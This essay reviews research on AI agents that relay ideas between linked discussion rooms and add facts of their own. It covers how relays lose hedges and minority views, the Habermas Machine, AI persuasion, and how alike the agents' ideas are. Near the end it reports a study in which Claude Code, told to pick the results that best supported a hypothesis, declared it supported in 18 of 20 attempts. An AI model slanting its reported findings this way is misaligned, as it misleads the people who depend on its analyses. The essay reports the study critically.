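A theorem they cite shows how guesses can converge without the group becoming more accurate. A crowd's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses. Suppose the right answer is 100 and two people guess 80 and 140. Their average is 110. The average squared error is 1,000 and the variance is 900, so the crowd's squared error is 100. If they influence each other and move to 95 and 125, both are closer to the truth and the average squared error falls to 325. But the variance falls to 225, so the crowd's squared error is still 100. If they then moved to 105 and 115, the truth would lie outside the range of their guesses, and their close agreement would mislead someone who asked them for advice.

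The choice of average matters too. For the question about murders, the true figure was 198, but the ordinary average of the first guesses was 838 because a few people guessed enormous numbers. The geometric mean, which gives less weight to extreme guesses, was 174. Across all the questions, the ordinary average beat an individual's first guess only 21% of the time, compared with 77% for the geometric mean. Students in one condition saw the ordinary average, which was a poor guide. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, found that showing everyone's estimates and showing only their average improved accuracy by similar amounts. Hiding the individual guesses may therefore matter less than showing a sensible average.

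Other studies contradict Lorenz and colleagues. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) calls their result surprising because in earlier work, feedback in the form of statistics or arguments made people more accurate. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned people to a network where everyone had equal influence, a network with one central person, or no network. Influence improved the group's estimates in the equal network and worsened them in the centralized one.

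Influence can improve the average guess because people with worse guesses tend to revise them more. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 90 and 150, an average of 120. If the first moves to 100 and the second to 110, the average drops to 105. In a centralized network, everyone moves toward the most central person, who may be the one who guessed 150. This agrees with Golub and Jackson's result, and it suggests that linked rooms could gain from influence as long as no room becomes a hub.

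In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) tried to settle the disagreement by reanalysing four experiments with 2,885 people in total. They found that the effect of a network's shape depends on how the first guesses are spread. The same links can help on one question and hurt on another, so a trial of linked rooms would need many questions of different kinds before we could conclude much about links in general.

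### Why separate debates are the benchmark

In most of these experiments, people saw numbers but did not discuss them. According to Mercier and Claidière's *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, discussion tends to reduce the variety and independence of opinions that averaging relies on, but in small groups it makes each person's answer more accurate.

Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, found a way to get both. They asked a live audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, with 20 seconds for each question. They then formed groups of five and had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions. Finally, they answered all eight alone again.

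The average of four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. Answers to the questions that nobody discussed improved by less than 3%, so a second chance to think does not explain the difference. The groups' answers were also more accurate than any of seven rules such as averaging members' guesses or deferring to the most confident person would have produced, so the groups were not simply following one of these rules. When Navajas and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 students, most said they had shared arguments and reasoned together. Four of the student groups, or 20 people, were also more accurate than the average of all 5,180 people in the original crowd.

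The most important result for linked rooms is that answers within each group moved closer together, while the groups' answers moved further apart. Averaging works best when errors are independent, and separate debates kept errors independent across groups. When Navajas and colleagues checked this, averaging the final answers of people from different groups gave 26% less error than averaging those of the same number of people who had debated together.

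These separate debates are almost exactly the unlinked rooms that the company's trials never included. They had the same number of people, a short time limit and a simple way to combine the answers. In the gumball trial, linked rooms halved the error of the survey average, and four unlinked groups in Buenos Aires did the same. The comparison is rough because the questions were different, but it means that halving a survey's error is not evidence that links help. Linked rooms have to beat separate debates by enough to make up for the independence they lose.

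How much they have to gain depends on how similar the links make the rooms' errors. If 15 rooms make unrelated errors, averaging their answers leaves 1/15, or about 7%, of a typical room's squared error. If the links give any two rooms' errors a correlation of 0.3, averaging leaves

0.3 + 0.7/15 = 0.35, or 35%

The links would then have to cut each room's squared error by about four-fifths just to match the accuracy of averaging unlinked rooms, which is a lot for a few relays to achieve. Links could help more if all the rooms start with the same bias, because averaging can't remove a shared error but one relayed fact might. A hidden profile is the extreme case. Links therefore have their best chance of helping when one room knows something that the others don't.

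Relaying evidence would affect the rooms differently from relaying answers. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, cites a 2025 follow-up in which Barrera-Lemarchand, Navajas and colleagues attribute the success of these debates to "collective problem decomposition", or breaking a question into parts. A group estimating the height of the Eiffel Tower might work out how many storeys would fit in it and how high a storey is. If an agent told other rooms that a storey is about three metres high, each could still make its own guess at the number of storeys, and their errors would stay largely independent. If it told them that another room had settled on 250 metres, some would probably stop working out their own answer.

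## What changes when a language model retells an idea

Suppose somebody in the traffic-cone session types, "I might be wrong, but my cousin runs a garden centre and thinks people would buy cone planters if they didn't blow over." A linking agent could tell the next room that another group likes planters because gardeners would buy them. Without adding anything, the agent has left out the doubt, the cousin and the wind problem. If the second room had heard that the planters blow over, someone there might have suggested a weighted base.

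To relay an idea, the software has to pick a remark out of the chat, shorten it, reword it, and choose how forcefully to voice it. Researchers have tested language models on all of these steps, but not inside linked rooms, so any conclusions about relays are inferred from other kinds of text.

### Which remarks get through

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a test of 18 language models on a job much like picking out a discussion group's main points. Americans wrote 300 opinions on each of ten public questions, and the models summarized them. The researchers trained a program on people's ratings of such summaries, then used it to score, from 0 to 1, how well each summary represented each opinion.

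For two of the questions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions and asked the writers whether their view differed from that of most Americans. All the models were worse at representing the people who said yes. The gap was as large as 0.08 for a question about tariffs and about 0.02 for one about how AI had changed people's lives. The researchers also used software to find the opinions with the most unusual content, and most models were also worse at representing these, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average. Randomly chosen opinions differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002, so chance doesn't explain the gaps. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models were only 0.07 apart in their overall scores.

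The people who felt they were in a minority were mostly not the ones with unusual opinions. Those who felt outnumbered often wrote hesitantly, even when many others agreed with them. Most people with unusual opinions, such as someone who used AI to help ferment kombucha, didn't realize their opinions were unusual. The researchers think the models overlooked hesitant opinions because they were less clear, and unusual ones because the models concentrated on the main patterns. The remark about cone planters is both hesitant and unusual.

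The models' overall scores were lowest for the smallest sets, of ten opinions, and rose until the sets reached about 100. So a model may not retell a minute of chat among five people more faithfully than it summarizes 1,000 opinions. But the scores also cover neutrality and usefulness to policymakers, so they don't show how well a model represents the members of a small group.

Human note-takers leave things out as well, but different people leave out different things. Suppose three rooms each think of planters, and any note-taker has a 50% chance of leaving the idea out. If three people take notes independently, the chance that at least one of them passes the idea on is

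1 − 0.5³ = 0.88

If the same language model works in all three rooms and evaluates the idea the same way each time, the chance stays at 50%. Models vary somewhat from one run to the next, so the real figure would probably fall in between. A shared blind spot therefore harms the whole group more than an equally large blind spot in one person.

### What shortening removes

In the game of telephone, players whisper a message from one to the next, and the last player says aloud what they heard. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) reported an early experiment with language models as the players. As the models passed texts along, the texts' toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length drifted toward certain levels, which depended on the model and its instructions.

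Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed messages through chains of 100 steps. At each step, a fresh copy of Gemini 3.0 Flash received only the previous copy's message and an instruction to share the important parts with the next agent. One chain started with a 195-word news story with 26 details about a library renovation. Across 100 repetitions of this chain, an average of 8.8 details survived, in about 50 words. The name of the city always survived, and the main sum of money usually did. Percentages, quotations and hedges such as "likely to increase" had half-lives of one to three steps.

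The traffic-cone session had time for at most 24 steps, and most ideas would have gone through far fewer, but losses are fastest in the early steps. Each relay seems to involve two rewrites, one when the software extracts an insight and another when the receiving room's agent phrases it. If half the hedges disappear at each rewrite, only a quarter survive a single relay.

This gives full connection an advantage that the network models leave out. Hardly any hedges would survive the string of relays an idea needs to cross a ring, but with full connection the idea needs only one relay. Full connection therefore protects ideas from repeated retelling, even though it also helps rooms agree too soon. People also interrupt the chain by adding their own doubts and details before an agent passes the idea on again, which Ghafouri and Ferrara's agents could not do.

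Another of Ghafouri and Ferrara's texts gave three views on how organizations should handle personal data. After 100 steps, an average of 0.91 of the three views remained, and the share of texts that acknowledged a trade-off had fallen from 100% to 59%. The surviving texts tended to replace "some people think" with a framework of principles or considerations, without taking a side. The count relied on keywords, so it would have missed a view that the model had completely reworded. Even so, people who hear a list of considerations may not realize that another group disagrees with them.

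Arguments also lose more detail when they are retold alongside others. In another test, a text gave four arguments about allowing apartment buildings in areas of single-family houses. Two were of a kind people find persuasive, such as the cost of housing, and two were weaker, such as lower traffic emissions. The emissions argument kept 34% of its key terms when retold alone but only 14% when retold with the other three. Arguments for and against were kept about equally often, so the model seemed to filter by strength rather than by political side.

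Thinkscape sends one insight at a time, which should therefore protect weaker arguments better than the patent's summary of all the rooms. This method can't protect an argument that the software never extracts. Losing weaker arguments matters on a rugged problem, where an idea that looks weak at first may be one change away from a good one.

Better instructions reduce some of these losses. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) revisits an earlier telephone game in which 15 AI agents, told to be as accurate as possible, had seemed to preserve a message well. Without that instruction, the message lost its meaning significantly faster. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mainly tested repeated translation, found that strict instructions and a lower temperature, which makes a model's output less random, reduced distortion but did not prevent it. A linking agent has a harder task because it must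 be brief as well as accurate.

### How sure the retold idea sounds

Thinkscape's relays are supposed to convey how strongly the other room felt. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models preserve that information. They asked five models to paraphrase sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports or rewrite them for general readers. Another model then judged whether the original or the new version sounded more certain.

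When language models paraphrased scientific findings, they changed how certain the findings sounded in 37.5% to 64% of cases, depending on the model, and in up to 75% of news-style rewrites. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Human journalists changed the certainty of the same findings 23.9% of the time, although they were writing under different conditions. The exact percentages are uncertain because the 129 people who checked a sample often disagreed. The model that judged the changes matched their average opinion better than a typical member of the group did.

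Nearly all the change in scientific sentences happened in the first rewrite, but medical sentences kept changing. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the medical sentences sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Telling the models to preserve certainty, along with other cautions, stopped them from making sentences sound more certain on average, but about 40% of the rewrites still sounded either more or less certain than the original. Lowering the temperature, which had helped with translation, made the problem worse.

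Ghafouri and Ferrara tested the same thing with ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain. The versions initially spanned 4.8 points on a 10-point assertiveness scale. After 100 steps they spanned 0.6 points, near the middle of the scale, because the tentative versions had become more assertive and the assertive ones milder. Belem and colleagues also found that models toned down 20% to 50% of the most confident scientific sentences, so the two studies agree more than their headline results suggest.

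This flattening could harm linked rooms more than a general bias toward confidence would. People could learn to discount agents that always sounded slightly too sure, but they can't correct for flattening if a hunch and a well-founded judgment sound the same. Suppose Room 1 is 90% sure that a product will sell, Room 2 is 55% sure that it won't, and their evidence is independent. A listener with no prior opinion who hears both should put the chance that it will sell at 88%. If both relays sound 70% sure, they cancel out, and the listener stays at 50%. Thinkscape already stores a confidence level with each insight, so its agents could state the level as a number instead of conveying it through wording.

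Rewording can also make a position less clear. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when asked only to correct the grammar. In a separate experiment, extensive use of a language model led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question. If the matching engine chose another room's objection to challenge a group, an agent that made the objection sound neutral would weaken that challenge.

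### The Habermas Machine

The best evidence that a language model can restate people's views fairly comes from the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested with 5,734 people (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). People in groups of up to five wrote their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. The system drafted group statements and used a simulated election to choose which ones to show them. Members ranked these and wrote criticisms of the winner, and the system drafted new statements in response.

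Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. The groups' views also moved closer together, which did not happen in discussions without a mediator. The AI's first statements weighted the majority and minority positions in proportion to their size, and its revised statements gave the minority more than its share. Human mediators included the minority position about as well, so better coverage of the minority does not explain the preference for the AI.

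This system probably served minorities better than the 18 summarizers for two reasons. It predicted each member's ranking, so a dissenter's likely reaction counted before anybody saw a statement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later paper by the same team, credits the simulated election with most of the system's success. Members could also read the statement and object to it. The person who suggested cone planters can't object, because the agent restates the idea in a room that person can't see. A linking agent could show its wording to the original room before sending it, which would take a few seconds and cause some distraction.

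Critics have mostly attacked the Habermas Machine's goal rather than its accuracy. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* points out that its designers built it to produce agreement and then counted agreement as success. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions what kind of agreement a consensus-generating AI can produce. As Zaghouani summarizes the argument, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas did not think discussion should be steered toward consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the system gives people a secondary role. These arguments don't challenge the measurements of how much weight it gave minorities. They apply less to linking agents, which carry disagreements between rooms, but a company that advertises how easily its groups converge is open to Noema's objection.

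The system's developers have their own doubts about larger groups. A statement that 1,000 people can accept may contain very little, and it would be hard to check against 1,000 opinions. They propose dividing people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. People could inspect the statements at every stage, but errors could add up. If one person at every table holds the same view and every table's statement omits it, a view with 100 supporters is missing from the next stage. The developers have not yet shown that the method works.

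In some newer systems, AI agents do the discussing. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate for people, because having to read and reply still limits how many can take part. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 5,947 discussions in which agents representing simulated people divided a budget among four priorities. The final budget was closer to the wishes of people whose agents wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later. The result also depended on which model the agent used. When agents relay ideas between groups, the length and timing of their messages might therefore affect how much weight an idea gets, regardless of its merits. But the agents in this study were addressing other AI agents, which may react differently from people.

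### The AI broker conjecture

Hemmatian and colleagues combine several of these concerns in their prediction about an "AI broker" between separate groups, which is almost exactly the role of an agent that links discussion rooms. They expect the broker to spread ideas faster but make them more alike, and to distort them because it has to compress and translate them.

The prediction rests on indirect evidence, and Hemmatian and colleagues label it a conjecture. They cite a 2021 result by Mani and colleagues that meaning degrades as messages pass through a chain of translations between agents whose vocabularies divide up the world differently. For the claim that AI makes groups more alike, they cite a 2025 study by Shiiku and colleagues of groups that created things together over many rounds. AI-only groups started out more varied, but mixed groups of people and AI kept their variety longest,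 because people tended to add new things while the AI preserved continuity. The result for mixed groups gives some hope for linked rooms, where people work on an idea between one retelling and the next.

Distortion can also make groups less alike. If each agent garbled the planter idea differently, 14 rooms would start from 14 versions, and one might be better than the original. Hemmatian and colleagues note that imperfect copying can slow agreement and keep a group exploring. The telephone-game studies suggest this is less likely with language models, because their errors tend in the same direction. If every agent drops the wind problem, all 14 rooms start from the same simplified planter.

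Hemmatian and colleagues argue that communication between people and AI loses so much information that groups need repeated messages to catch errors. Thinkscape's matching engine avoids repeats, which helps keep people from counting one argument several times. But a group that hears an idea only once, in one agent's words, cannot check it against another version. Sending the original remark along with the agent's version would let people spot errors without mistaking the two versions for separate arguments.

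Hemmatian and colleagues think that an AI that decides who sees what could affect a group even more than a broker. The matching engine makes that decision, so an experiment that removed the linking agents altogether would not show whether the agents' wording or the engine's choices had made the difference. To isolate the wording, researchers could have the engine choose the same remarks for every group, deliver them word for word to some groups, in a human note-taker's summary to others, and through a linking agent to the rest, and then count the distinct ideas each group developed. The original remarks might do badly because they are hard to follow, since outsiders in the study by Fay and colleagues had trouble following small-group talk.

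### How persuasive a relay might be

A relay may also change more minds than a human visitor bringing the same idea. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people chat with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes about a British policy proposal, and measured how far their agreement moved on a 100-point scale. Participants were not told whether the persuader was human. Ordinary people moved them by 4.7 points, elite debaters by 8.3, and AI by 4.6 points more than the debaters.

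The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching, who moved people by 9.7 points. Relays are short, so this result suggests that they would not outperform an expert's messages, but that even a brief AI message could be about twice as persuasive as one from an ordinary stranger, the most likely human visitor to a room.

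That comparison could easily overstate the effect in linked rooms. The AI in the experiment was trying to persuade one person, who had nobody else to consult, while a linking agent speaks to five people who can object. The AI's effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers surveyed people again, a median of ten months later. Participants in linked rooms know that the agent is an AI, but this may not make them harder to persuade, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labeling messages as coming from an AI has not made them less persuasive.

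The evidence is less clear on whether overconfident wording adds to the danger. Belem and colleagues cite research in which more confident AI answers changed people's beliefs more, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that differences in hedging and emphasis did not explain their AI's advantage. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a much better predictor of its persuasive effect, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. A distorted retelling could therefore be as convincing as a faithful one.

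If the number of claims matters as much in a room of five, the matching engine's preference for challenges could work against a minority. Suppose 14 rooms favour planters and one favours lamps. The engine sends the case for lamps to the 14 rooms, but one room's arguments soon run out. The lamp room can receive a new argument for planters with every relay until the session ends, up to 24 in 12 minutes. That is twice as many claims as the length-limited AI made in a whole conversation. Capping the number of challenges each room receives would give the lamp room more time to develop its idea.

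## AI agents that add ideas of their own

When every room favours the same answer, the matching engine may have no challenge to send. A contributor agent can supply one from outside the group. But if the agents in every room run on the same language model, they may raise the same few points everywhere.

### How contributor agents work

Unanimous AI (2026) began selling three types of contributor agent in August. Knowledge agents search an organization's records, scouting agents search the internet, and brainstorming agents suggest options that nobody has raised. The company labels their contributions as coming from an AI.

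Schumann and colleagues describe how a scouting agent joins a conversation. A language model reads each new block of a room's chat and rates how much the room needs information. If someone asks the agent a question or is unsure of a fact, the agent looks up the answer and replies quickly. If the information would only add background, the agent waits until it has been quiet for a while. It searches the web from several angles, stores the facts it finds, and turns some of them into a short message with the source attached.

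Rosenberg recommends giving every room its own contributor agent, to protect variety. In an example with 14 rooms, each agent follows a different conversation, so each brings up different facts at different times and in different words. The whole group can then consider a wide range of facts at once, and linking agents carry the most useful ones between rooms.

This is plausible when the conversations differ. An agent in a group arguing about pitchers should look up different facts from one in a group arguing about batters. But Rosenberg gives no measurements of how much the agents' contributions vary, and groups that spend five minutes on the same baseball game will probably ask many of the same questions.

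### What the trials found

The first trial, in 2024, used a simpler agent called an Infobot, which had current baseball statistics and spoke only when asked a question. Once a week for ten weeks, 25 fans in five linked rooms chose a fantasy baseball team on a fixed budget. Rosenberg reports that the groups performed at the 73rd percentile, while their members averaged the 50th percentile on their own.

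That result is weak evidence about the Infobots, because the groups also had discussion and linking agents. According to The Living Library's *Conversational Swarms of Humans and AI Agents enable Hybrid Collaborative Decision-making*, a summary of the study, sessions with Infobots scored slightly higher than sessions without them, but the difference was not statistically significant. Members did contribute more evenly when an Infobot was present, and 85% of participants said the Infobot had made their decisions stronger.

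The company's 2026 World Cup trial had no comparison group. In June, Unanimous AI (2026) announced that 44 people and 11 contributor agents had debated for 40 minutes and picked Spain to win, with France second. In August, after Spain had won, the company reported 80 people and 20 agents without explaining the difference. Prediction markets had rated Spain and France almost equally before the tournament, so the group had picked one of two favourites. The August announcement also credits the trial with predicting an early upset for Germany, but the June announcement mentions no such prediction and lists Germany among the contenders. About 91% of participants found the agents helpful, but the Infobot trial shows that such ratings are a poor guide to results.

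Schumann and colleagues ran a much better test of scouting agents in August 2026. In each of five sessions, 24 to 32 baseball fans split into rooms of four or five to forecast that evening's games. The researchers gave an agent to a random half of the rooms for one question, then to the other half for the next. Rooms had four and a half minutes per question to predict either the winner or whether total runs would exceed the bookmakers' line. The researchers describe no relays between rooms, so the study tests contributor agents on their own.

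Rooms with an agent picked the winner 76.4% of the time, compared with 60.0% for rooms without one. Based on the betting odds, about 56% of the picks from rooms with an agent and 55% of those from rooms without one should have been right, so the agents did not simply steer people toward the favourites. On total runs, rooms with an agent were right 41.2% of the time and rooms without one 44.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Schumann and colleagues suspect that the fans knew too little about run totals to make good use of the agents' facts.

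The evidence for the gain in predicting winners is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests, because several rooms predicted the same games. Each set of winner predictions came from 58 room forecasts, but these covered only about 17 games. If the agents in three rooms found the same facts online and pushed all three rooms the same way, the three forecasts would provide little more evidence than one.

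When comparing the rooms with agents to the betting odds, the researchers put the chance of doing so well by luck at 0.2%, but this treats every forecast as independent. If those rooms had always agreed with one another, their record would amount to about 13 right out of 17 games, which luck would produce about 7% of the time. The true chance is probably between these two figures. The researchers' main analysis found that agents reduced the average forecasting error by 25% (p = 0.006). That p-value is probably too low as well, because the analysis allows for some games being harder to predict than others, but not for agents helping on some games and hurting on others.

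Each room's forecast is a number, so the researchers could use the same data to check whether rooms with agents gave more similar forecasts for a given game than rooms without them. They don't report this comparison, which would test Rosenberg's claim that separate agents keep rooms different.

In one conversation from the study, a room favoured the Boston Red Sox over the San Francisco Giants, partly because its members thought San Francisco's pitching was weak. The agent added that the Giants' starting pitcher, Webb, had done well in recent games. The room became less sure but still picked Boston, by one or two runs. Boston won by two, so the agent's fact improved the forecast even though it favoured the losing team. If the agents in other rooms also mentioned Webb, though, all of those rooms would have moved in the same direction.

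Contributor agents also take up a fair share of the conversation, writing 18% of the messages in their rooms. The four or five people in each room together typed only about three messages a minute. If a linking agent also posted once or twice a minute there, between about a third and a half of all the messages would come from outside the room. That is well above the share of outside links that worked best in the simulation by Fang and colleagues, though the comparison is rough.

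### One model in every room

Agents that supply the same ideas to every room can make the rooms alike even if no ideas pass between them. Suppose 20 facts bear on a decision, and the agent in each of 14 rooms brings up four of them. If each agent chooses its four at random, two rooms will share about one fact on average, and about 19 of the 20 will come up in at least one room. If every agent instead chooses from the five most obvious facts, two rooms will share about three, and only those five will come up in any room.

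The concern goes back to a creative-writing experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), who found that help from AI made individual writers' stories more creative but the stories as a whole more alike. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) tested for the same effect on a task much like the one with the traffic cones. They compared 200 ideas from GPT-4 with 200 of the ideas that 50 MBA students had proposed in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, for products that college students might buy for $50 or less.

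GPT-4's product ideas were better on average than the students'. College-age Americans put their chance of buying the students' products at about 40%, and GPT-4's at 46% or 49%, depending on whether its prompt had included examples of good ideas. Of the 40 best-rated ideas, 35 came from GPT-4. Students' ideas did no better when a language model rewrote them in GPT-4's style, so GPT-4's advantage did not come from how it presented its ideas.

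However, GPT-4's ideas were much more alike than the students'. Terwiesch and colleagues measured diversity as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of ideas, so a higher number means more variety. The students' ideas scored 0.773, while GPT-4's scored 0.585 without examples and 0.572 with them. Text length can distort this kind of measure, but the ideas were similar in length, averaging 63 words for the students and about 70 for GPT-4. When the researchers had a model rewrite all 400 ideas, at least 80% of the gap remained, so most of the gap came from the ideas rather than the wording.

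They then tried several ways of getting more varied ideas, mostly with GPT-4o, a later model.

| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Models from four companies, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o, given random personas such as a nursing student on night shifts | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o, given random Shakespeare sonnets | 0.686 |
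| GPT-4o, asked for 100 ideas at a time | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o, asked twice to make existing ideas bolder | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o, asked for one idea in each of many separate sessions | 0.452 |

The bottom row, which most resembles having one contributor agent in each room, shows the least variety. A model that writes 100 ideas in one session can avoid repeating itself because its earlier ideas are part of its input. Separate sessions don't share ideas, so each tends to produce the model's most likely answer. Independence makes people's separate guesses useful, but it doesn't help copies of one model because they start out nearly identical.

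But contributor agents in real rooms also read what people are saying, which is the best defence of Rosenberg's argument. GPT-4o came close to the students' diversity when each idea had to solve a problem that a student had identified. Adding sonnets to the prompt, which varied it without giving the model anything useful to work on, barely raised its score. Agents are therefore likely to contribute different ideas if the rooms have already taken the problem in different directions. At the start of a session, when every room has only the organizer's question, the agents will probably behave much more like the separate sessions. Organizers could avoid this by keeping contributor agents quiet for the first few minutes.

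An agent that refines a room's ideas could also reduce variety between rooms, even if each room started with different ideas. When GPT-4o made ideas bolder, many of them gained the same features, especially scents. Fourteen rooms might begin with 14 different uses for a traffic cone and end up with 14 uses that all involve scent.

An easy remedy is to run the agents in different rooms on different companies' models, since the pool of ideas from four companies' models was not significantly less diverse than the students' ideas. Asking one model for more ideas also helps, but slowly. The average distance from each student idea to the closest GPT-4o idea fell only from 0.546 to 0.478 as the number of GPT-4o ideas rose from 100 to 1,000. A session in which 15 agents each offered four ideas would produce only 60.

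Two caveats to these results favour contributor agents. The newest model in the study dated from February 2025, and later models generally produced more varied ideas than the original GPT-4, though the improvement was not steady. Some of the lost variety may also matter little, since the student ideas least like any of the model's tended to be the ones people were least willing to buy. However, students and GPT-4 produced equal numbers of ideas that rated above the midpoint for both novelty and purchase intent, so a company that relied on the model alone would risk missing the students' half.

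### How variety changes as more people use an agent

The effect on a whole group depends on how many people use the agent and what they do with its ideas. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) asked people to write very short stories and suggest scientific hypotheses, with and without AI help. One task was to explain why the stars were disappearing one by one. People suggested that an artist was erasing them, that a huge cloud was passing, or that aliens were draining their energy. The model suggested a drifting sheet of dark matter, a sheet of organisms resembling dark matter, and a living wave of dark matter.

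The researchers then used the collected answers to calculate how variety would change as more people used the agent. Imagine picking two people at random and measuring how much their answers differ. If a share *x* of the group uses the agent, the average difference is

difference = (1 − *x*)² × *H* + *x*² × *A* + 2*x*(1 − *x*) × *B*

where *H* is the average difference between two people who work alone, *A* is the difference between two who use the agent, and *B* is the difference between one of each. Suppose *H* is 0.80, *A* is 0.60 and *B* is 0.85. If half the group uses the agent, the average difference falls slightly, to about 0.78, and if everyone does, it falls to 0.60.

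A group can also become more varied when only some of its members use the agent. If a mixture of models raises *A* to 0.75, the difference is 0.81 when half the group uses them, which is higher than when nobody or everybody does. Nguyen and colleagues found that several curves peaked in the middle when they replaced a single model with five models and a range of personas. The mixture increased variety in most of the settings they tested. This suggests putting contributor agents in only some of the rooms, as Schumann and colleagues did for their experiment.

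How people used the agent affected variety as much as the choice of model did. Variety fell fastest when people copied the agent's answer. People who took only ideas from the agent and wrote their own answers all used the same model, yet their hypotheses were more varied than those of people working alone, and their stories were only slightly less varied. Variety was lower when people supplied the ideas and the agent wrote the answers.

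A contributor agent most resembles the setting where the agent supplies ideas and people develop them, so this finding is encouraging for the design. But if a linking agent then carries the result to another room, a model also writes the final version, with the losses that come from retelling. Nguyen and colleagues caution that people in their study followed a fixed sequence of steps and did not hold a conversation, and that the researchers calculated the effect of adoption by mixing sets of answers instead of watching people choose whether to use the agent.

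The formula can still help predict an agent's effect. Nguyen and colleagues used it to predict how variety would change in settings they had left out of their calculations, based on how varied the agent's answers were, how far they differed from people's, and how strongly the agent influenced people when it ran on a different model. Their typical error was about 0.016, half that of a prediction based only on the number of people adopting the agent. The makers of a contributor agent could run a similar check before a session by comparing 50 answers from people with 50 from the agent.

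### Agents that choose varied methods

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) found much more variety among AI agents in a study of data analysis, *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*. They asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Earlier, 73 teams of researchers had done the same task with the same data, but their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive because they analysed the data in different ways. Each agent did the whole task 20 times, with no memory of earlier attempts.

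Claude Code tried about three times as many analyses per attempt as Codex, which tried about as many as a typical human team. The agents' estimates were mostly in line with people's. The researchers also measured the similarity of each pair of analyses by dividing the number of choices they shared by the number of choices made in either. The similarity was typically about 0.45 for two analyses by Claude Code, the same as for two by people, and 0.70 for two by Codex.

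This is evidence against the idea that copies of one model always do the same thing. The agents were newer than any of the models in the product study, which may explain some of the difference. The task probably matters too, since an analyst makes a long series of decisions with several standard options for each, while someone inventing a product starts from scratch.

The study provides less evidence on whether agents in separate rooms would differ, because its similarity scores pool all of an agent's analyses and don't separate variety within one attempt from variety between attempts. If Claude Code worked through the same 50 analyses every time, each attempt would look varied but a second attempt would add nothing. In linked discussions, that would mean diverse ideas within each room but little difference between rooms.

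On some choices, both agents' attempts covered a narrower range than the human teams' work. Half of Claude Code's attempts used the same 13 countries as an earlier published study, compared with 30% of Codex's and 25% of the human teams'. Eastern Europe was included in 10% of one agent's attempts and 5% of the other's, compared with 25% of the human teams'. The two agents also resembled each other more than either resembled people, although different companies make them. Using models from different companies may therefore not remove some of the gaps they share.

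When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to choose the results that best supported the hypothesis, the number of attempts that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 in 20 to 18 in 20, though the estimates themselves hardly changed. The same instruction raised Codex's number only from 3 to 5. An organizer who writes one slanted prompt for all the contributor agents could bias the discussion in every room at once. Labels on the agents' messages would not reveal this, because each fact might be accurate even though the selection was biased.

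### Bots in human networks

Experiments with much simpler bots suggest that an artificial agent can help a group by being a little unpredictable. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Shirado and Christakis (2017), in which bots that behaved slightly randomly helped groups of people reach agreement by getting them out of arrangements they were stuck in.

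A small puzzle shows how this can happen. Four people stand in a row, and each must choose red or blue so that no neighbours match. They have chosen red, blue, blue, red. The two in the middle match, but if either of them switches, that person will match the neighbour on the other side instead, so neither has a reason to switch. If a bot takes the third person's place and occasionally switches at random, the fourth person then has a reason to switch, and the row becomes red, blue, red, blue.

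The bots helped because their behaviour did not depend on what already looked best. A contributor agent that always offers the most relevant fact, or a matching engine that always sends the strongest challenge, selects what already looks best. An occasional random relay or unlikely suggestion might help a stuck group more, though most would waste a little of its time.

Ueshima and colleagues (2024), in *Simple autonomous agents can enhance creative semantic discovery by human groups*, used bots in a role closer to that of linking agents. Networks of people searched a large collection of words for the one worth the most points. In some networks, bots passed on words that their neighbours had found. Bots that passed on the most similar words improved the search, but only when the collection was easy to navigate, so the result may not carry over to rugged problems.

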